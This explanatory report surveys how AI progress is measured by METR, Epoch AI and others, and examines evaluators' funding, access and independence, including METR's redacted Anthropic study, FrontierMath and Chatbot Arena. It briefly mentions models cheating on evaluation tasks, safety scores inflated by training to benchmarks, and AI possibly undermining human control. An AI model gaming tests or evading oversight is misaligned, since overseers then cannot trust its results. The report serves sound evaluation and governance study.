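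Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A difference in how people were timed would not explain this, because it would affect the level of a series but not its growth. Still, four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks that employees give to models probably change as the models improve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

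METR's series covers one broad kind of work and needs new tasks whenever models master the old ones. Epoch AI instead builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from whatever benchmarks are available, and in mid-2026 it was combining scores from 41.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark at the same time, together with a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and otherwise follows the same kind of curve as METR's:

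ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (*C* − *D*)

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and Model A scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The first benchmark's difficulty then equals A's capability, and the second is ten points harder. Model B has never taken the first benchmark but scores 50% on the second, so it is ten points more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score 73% on the first benchmark. With thousands of scores, Epoch AI can compare models that have no test in common, and the comparisons depend much less on any single score than in this example.

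The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placed all other models relative to them, so a model at 165 is not 10% better than one at 150. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff, in which Epoch AI gave up METR's easily understood unit to cover many more benchmarks.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its capabilities index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year. This suggests that progress has sped up, though a rate based on two models is only a rough guide. One purpose of the index, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced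 the method, is to detect rapid accelerations like those that might follow if AI began to automate AI research.

#### Borrowed tests and borrowed faults

Epoch AI wrote only a few of the benchmarks in its index, so the index depends on the choices and mistakes of many other organisations. Gaps in coverage are the hardest problem to fix, because hardly anyone has written good tests of skills such as working with colleagues or judging a research direction. Adding more mathematics and coding tests makes the index more precise about those subjects but doesn't fill the gaps.

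Saturation is a smaller problem for the index than for a single benchmark, because harder tests can take over from easier ones, but it still makes estimates less reliable when scores approach 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% on a benchmark corresponds to 0.8 points of capability, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to more than five. A couple of lucky answers, or a few questions with wrong official answers, can therefore change the estimate far more at high scores. Epoch AI's margins of error include this uncertainty, but readers often quote only the central figure.

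Wrong answers in a benchmark also distort the scale by lowering the scores of strong models. On the uncorrected FrontierMath, a model that solved 90% of the sound problems would have scored only about 52% overall. Under the formula, a score of 52% means that the model's capability is about equal to the benchmark's difficulty, even though this model has almost mastered the material. The formula also overestimates the benchmark's difficulty, which offsets some of this error, and the other 40 benchmarks limit the effect of the rest.

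The index also needs scores that different testers obtained in comparable ways. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt and lists better infrastructure for "apples-to-apples" comparisons among its planned improvements. The formula treats a gap of ten percentage points caused by a scaffold the same as one caused by a better model. And if companies tend to report the tests on which a new model does well, the missing scores aren't a random sample. Epoch AI's own reruns reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

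A single number also summarizes models well only if they differ mainly in overall capability. Epoch AI has found a second pattern in benchmark scores, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models share it. Two models with the same index value can therefore have quite different strengths, so individual test scores are a better guide to choosing a model for a particular job.

### Compilations and changing versions

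Stanford's AI Index, published every year by Stanford HAI, covers a much wider range of topics than METR or Epoch AI, including research papers, investment, laws and public opinion as well as benchmark scores. Its staff mostly collect other organisations' figures rather than test models themselves. For example, its count of notable models by type of developer uses Epoch AI's data. This makes the report a convenient reference, but yearly publication is slow for a field in which the best time horizon may grow tenfold between editions.

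Compiling other organizations' results also makes it easy to overestimate how much evidence there is. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its numbers directly from METR's analysis, so a reader who finds the same upward line on both sites and in a few news articles has found only one set of measurements. Compiling can also introduce errors. Epoch AI's page first describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete, then correctly defines it in the methods section as the 50% point on a fitted curve.

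Artificial Analysis, a commercial evaluator, runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself and combines the results into one score. This gives it more control over settings than Epoch AI has. It also publishes results for new models quickly, which customers need. The drawback is that the index changes. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, written about the fifth version in October 2026, Lambert (2026) argues that AI developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

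When Artificial Analysis replaces a test, the scale of its overall score changes. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three tests, for an average of 70%. If the firm drops the first test because every leading model now scores about 90% on it, and the same model gets 15% on the replacement, the average falls to 45%. The firm can rerun current models under the new version, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. So the 65 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 is useful for comparing that model with that month's other models, but much less useful for comparing it with a model from 2024.

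Epoch AI's method makes it easier to replace an old test with a new one, because results from models that have taken both show how much harder the new test is. New results can still shift existing estimates, since every score affects the others. METR's January revision caused similar shifts, so METR published the old and new time horizons side by side.

### Why nonprofits keep the leading series

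People have suggested several reasons why independent research organisations, and not universities, run the two leading series. The evidence for them is uneven.

Permanent staff are the best-documented requirement for tracking AI progress over time. METR added models to its series 15 times between March 2025 and May 2026. For each model, its staff first run a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults, then run the full set six times. They use language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious attempts. METR says this takes at least one to two weeks. It also has to repair old tasks and write longer ones, a need METR (2026) stressed in its February progress report. A doctoral student could do this work for a year or so, but would get little academic credit for repeated updates.

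METR doesn't have enough staff to keep its time-horizon series complete. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate, and it warns readers not to treat the series as a full record of the most capable models.

Freedom from publication deadlines is a plausible advantage, but there is little direct evidence for it. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, whatever the date. But Kwa and colleagues also took their method through NeurIPS review while the series continued, so a deadline does not have to stop updates. Nobody seems to have asked academics whether they gave up a trend series because of conference deadlines.

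Whether an organization tracks AI progress over time may depend as much on its purpose as on its resources. METR prioritizes models whose results it needs to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and those risks depend on how capabilities are trending. METR's David Rein discussed its reasons for measuring capabilities in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), which is about time horizons. Epoch AI designed its index to follow capabilities over longer periods than one benchmark allows. Most academic authors, by contrast, consider a benchmark finished when the paper comes out.

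Model builders have more staff and money than any of these organisations. OpenAI and Google have started to publish internal time horizons, but each company tests its own models on its own private work, so nobody can repeat the measurements or plot them on a common chart. A company that ranked its rivals every month would also struggle to convince readers that it was neutral.

These explanations don't rule out universities or companies tracking progress over time. Stanford has kept its AI Index going for years, and Artificial Analysis tests new models faster than METR does. There are only two leading series, so it is also possible that METR and Epoch AI lead mainly because each had a good idea early and stuck with it.

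Money for timing people will probably be the more important explanation in future. The hours spent on timing in the original study are on record, though not what they cost. METR typically makes about four timed attempts per task. At that rate, timing people on 31 week-long tasks would take nearly 5,000 hours, about twice the total in the original study. If half of the attempts failed, as they did then, many tasks would still have only two usable times. Long tasks now decide where the leading models stand, and METR's January revision relied on estimates of how long people would take for 26 of its 31 long tasks.

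## Funding, access and independence

Timing people on long tasks costs money, and studying a model before its release requires its owner's permission. Organisations that measure AI therefore depend on funders and model builders, both of whom may care how the results turn out. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, which each describe one arrangement in detail and so can show that a problem occurs but not how often. People also tend to write about disputed arrangements, so the cases below are probably more troubled than average.

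### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

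*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

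METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR team agreed, but not all.

The public part of the argument relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these methods fitted the data about equally well.

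When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmark scores therefore make some acceleration likely, but its size is still very uncertain. METR's estimate of "around twice" also draws on evidence that readers can't see.

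METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment in minutes may still wait days for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

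AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help other developers speed up.

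METR published a table of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another team might have interpreted the same data differently. But readers can at least see from the table roughly what is missing, which they usually can't from a company's own system card.

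Access also let METR compare a public statement with its private version. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of that risk report, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would probably have assumed the estimate was further below two.

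The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before its release, mainly from information Anthropic supplied, and the summary appeared in Anthropic's system card. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication.

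| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October, misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
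| 5 November, research acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

The assessment with the most access also had the heaviest redactions. METR's misalignment review used one document, so it contained less confidential information to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom an evaluator had.

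Midway through the November study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question and disclosed the change.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

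These reviews are good evidence that METR can criticise a company and still get access to it, but they can't show whether METR has softened or left out other criticism. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What a university team could have found

A university team with only public access could have measured the trend in released models. On Epoch AI's public index, recent progress was about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier trend. This matches METR's estimate for all developers, although a rate based on two models could match it by chance.

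With only public models, the same team would have struggled to show that Anthropic in particular had sped up. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, a date outsiders didn't know.

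Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models for METR's November update, so their results can show that models are getting better at research tasks, but not how much of a company's progress comes from using the models.

Outsiders can also use company announcements as evidence. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He noted that some colleagues disagreed, and that he had checked the mathematics with Claude but not with another person.

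A standard economic formula shows why such conclusions depend on assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to *c*ᵃ × *w*¹⁻ᵃ, where *c* is the amount of code, *w* is all other work and *a* is the importance of code. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2 if *a* is a third but only 1.2 if *a* is a tenth. If AI also writes twice as many lines for the same job, the amount of useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2 when *a* is a third. Readers can't work out *a* or how wordy the code is from the public number.

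Company statements about AI's effects can be too vague to assess without first interpreting them. After Anthropic reported a fourfold increase in its employees' productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the figure before assessing it. On one reading, AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed. The article describes that as very unlikely, but it was written without the internal data needed to settle the matter.

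Universities can also run surveys. METR (2026) asked people in technical jobs how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of the work. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Such surveys measure opinions about productivity, while the Anthropic study was about how fast the models improved.

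A university team could have shown that public models were improving quickly, and perhaps a little faster than before, but it could not have ruled out extra computing as the cause or estimated how much AI contributed. It could have published all its data, so anyone who doubted the result could have redone the analysis. METR's study answers a more important question, but readers have to take much more of it on trust.

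### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A funder can gain access to a test, as happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI later had to correct. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned OpenAI had paid for Epoch AI's math benchmark only around the time of o3's record. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding sooner. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it either.

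Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI funded the benchmark. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of questions kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results. It acknowledged that it had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough to contributors, researchers or the public.

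Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems. None of these accounts offers evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But a company that has seen the problems can gain an advantage over competitors that haven't, even without training on them. It can choose the version of a model that does best on the problems, or buy practice material in the same areas of mathematics.

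The holdout set was meant to address these worries, but it did not exist when OpenAI announced the o3 score. In January 2025, an Effective Altruism Forum commenter named bruce pointed this out because some readers had taken Epoch AI's statements to mean that the set was ready.

Even a finished holdout set can detect only a large advantage from having seen the other problems. Suppose the holdout set has 50 problems, the company has seen another 250 of equal difficulty, and its model would solve 40% of either set without that advantage. The standard errors are then 6.9 points for the small set and 3.1 for the large one, or 7.6 for the difference between the two scores. That difference would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. If the sets differ in difficulty, testers would also have to compare the difference with those for other companies' models.

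Epoch AI has become more open about its funding since then. Its page for donors lists contracts with AI companies such as Google and with government agencies, alongside grants and donations. Epoch AI also found widespread errors in FrontierMath, which is some evidence of independence because the finding embarrassed Epoch AI and affected a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. However, OpenAI still owned the 300 problems.

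### Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and the team behind it formed a company in 2025. Visitors vote between answers from unnamed models, and these votes determine each model's rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta was the most extreme example, testing 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

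Arena disputed some of the paper's claims. It said it published a score only for the model a company released, and that this rule stopped companies from simply reporting their best private result.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model on Arena, and chance typically moves each rating by ten points. The highest-rated one will score about 20 points too high on average, which on Arena's scale is like winning 53% of votes instead of half. This false lead disappears if Arena collects new votes after the release.

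But the versions may also differ in how much voters like them. If those real differences are typically ten points too, the best version's measured lead will be about 28 points, and about half of it will remain after the new votes. The company has then found the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most capable one. Arena's rule deals with luck but not with this kind of selection. A smaller builder that can test only one or two versions benefits little from such selection.

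Access to the voting data may also help. The paper found that even limited additional data could improve performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena questions. This is a relative gain, so a model scoring 20% would reach about 42%. It is also the largest gain reported, and the test closely resembles the extra data. The result shows that models can learn what scores well on Arena, but it is little evidence that they become better at anything else.

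The private tests of Llama 4 took place before or around the time the team set up its company, so becoming a company can't have caused them. A university project also needs new models to test, and letting developers test theirs privately is one way to get them. But becoming a company gave the team another reason to please developers, who are obvious customers for a firm that sells evaluations.

### Grants, donations, customers and taxes

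Each kind of organisation faces some pressure from its funding. The table gives the main source for each, though many organisations have several.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Pressure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Research grants | Produce new work that can be published before the grant ends | Open data, peer review, disclosure of funding |
| METR | Philanthropy | Study the risks that donors worry about, keep companies willing to give access | Refusal of AI company money, disclosure of ties and redactions |
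| Commercial evaluators | Customers | Keep clients happy, produce results that are easy to sell | Published methods, clients who can compare results with their own experience |
| Government institutes | Taxes | Follow ministers' priorities and national interests | Questions from legislators, benchmarks chosen in advance |

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to METR. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

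METR's rule on donations was once looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such donations made up less than half of its funding. She said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also wrote that fundraising limited its hiring, particularly because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

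Free use of models is harder to give up. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, and all five have given it access and tokens. Without that support, METR would have to pay for its tests from donations, and it still couldn't test unreleased models.

METR probably faces opposing pressures from its donors and from the companies that give it access. Donors who fear catastrophic risks might reward alarming findings, while companies might prefer to give access to evaluators who reassure the public. These pressures do not necessarily cancel out, and even without a direct request from either side, they may affect which questions METR studies first.

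Commercial evaluators' incentives depend heavily on who their customers are. A hospital that tests a model before buying it wants to learn about its faults, while a company that pays for a test of its own model may prefer good news. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He may be right, but his firm evaluates AI systems for clients and could gain business if they wanted broader evaluations.

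Government institutes have tax funding, so they don't need customers, but they still need models to test. National interests can also make people doubt their results, as with CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models, even when the institute has chosen its benchmarks in advance. A government institute is one of METR's funders, so similar findings from the two may not be independent.

### The dispute over personal ties

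In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to the way government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The proposal shifted attention from evaluators' funding to their friends, families and beliefs.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time.

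Gyges also notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits having no proof.

The grant chain shows a connection but not any influence over METR's results. Anthropic's power to end the access is a more serious problem, because it would exist even without personal ties between METR and the company. Whether METR's size is a problem depends on what people expect from it. A team of two or three can investigate one question over eleven weeks, but it can't monitor a whole company.

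METR had earlier rejected the role of auditor. It said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors.

Curi reported in Axios that critics had singled out some evaluators for their links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI risk. METR had helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

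METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That settles the simplest version of the complaint, that he was a board member during the investigation, but leaves open whether he was already discussing the position then and how METR handled the relationship.

AI companies and safety officials defended ties between evaluators and companies by arguing that expertise is scarce. They said the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading company are well placed to judge its models. This is a good reason to hire them, but the shortage also makes conflicts of interest more likely, since the same few people can easily move between evaluators and companies.

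In METR's study at Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict of interest review that person's work. An evaluator can do this even when experts are scarce, as long as it has at least one other qualified person. The review works less well if the reviewer also has friends at the company.

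Other proposals would replace one conflict of interest with another. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These reviewers would have expertise but also a strong interest in finding faults. Large consultancies have fewer ties to the AI safety community, but they may hope to win other business from the companies they assess. Anthropic has engaged one of them, Accenture, as well as METR and SecureBio.

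### From access to evidence

In response to companies' promises of access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access to a company's operations does not by itself produce useful results. An evaluator with such access may still lack the right data, a reliable method, or permission to publish.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. The arrangement doesn't involve money, but it is hard to call the team completely independent operationally.

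EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The November assessment was strong on expertise but weak on repeatability, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can redo the analysis with the full evidence.

A lack of methods may be as much of a problem as a lack of data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives her personal view that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on safety benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on the rules for preparing them. Cotra argues that AI has no such rules yet, and that people can't develop them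 if they must rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

Her argument is a reason to publish more than a verdict, but companies will not publish everything. One compromise is to let another body read the withheld evidence in confidence. The British Parliament's business committee asked for this on 27 November, when its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing material. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

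Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Members of Parliament probably couldn't repeat METR's analysis, but with Anthropic's permission they could show the evidence to an expert who had no part in the study.
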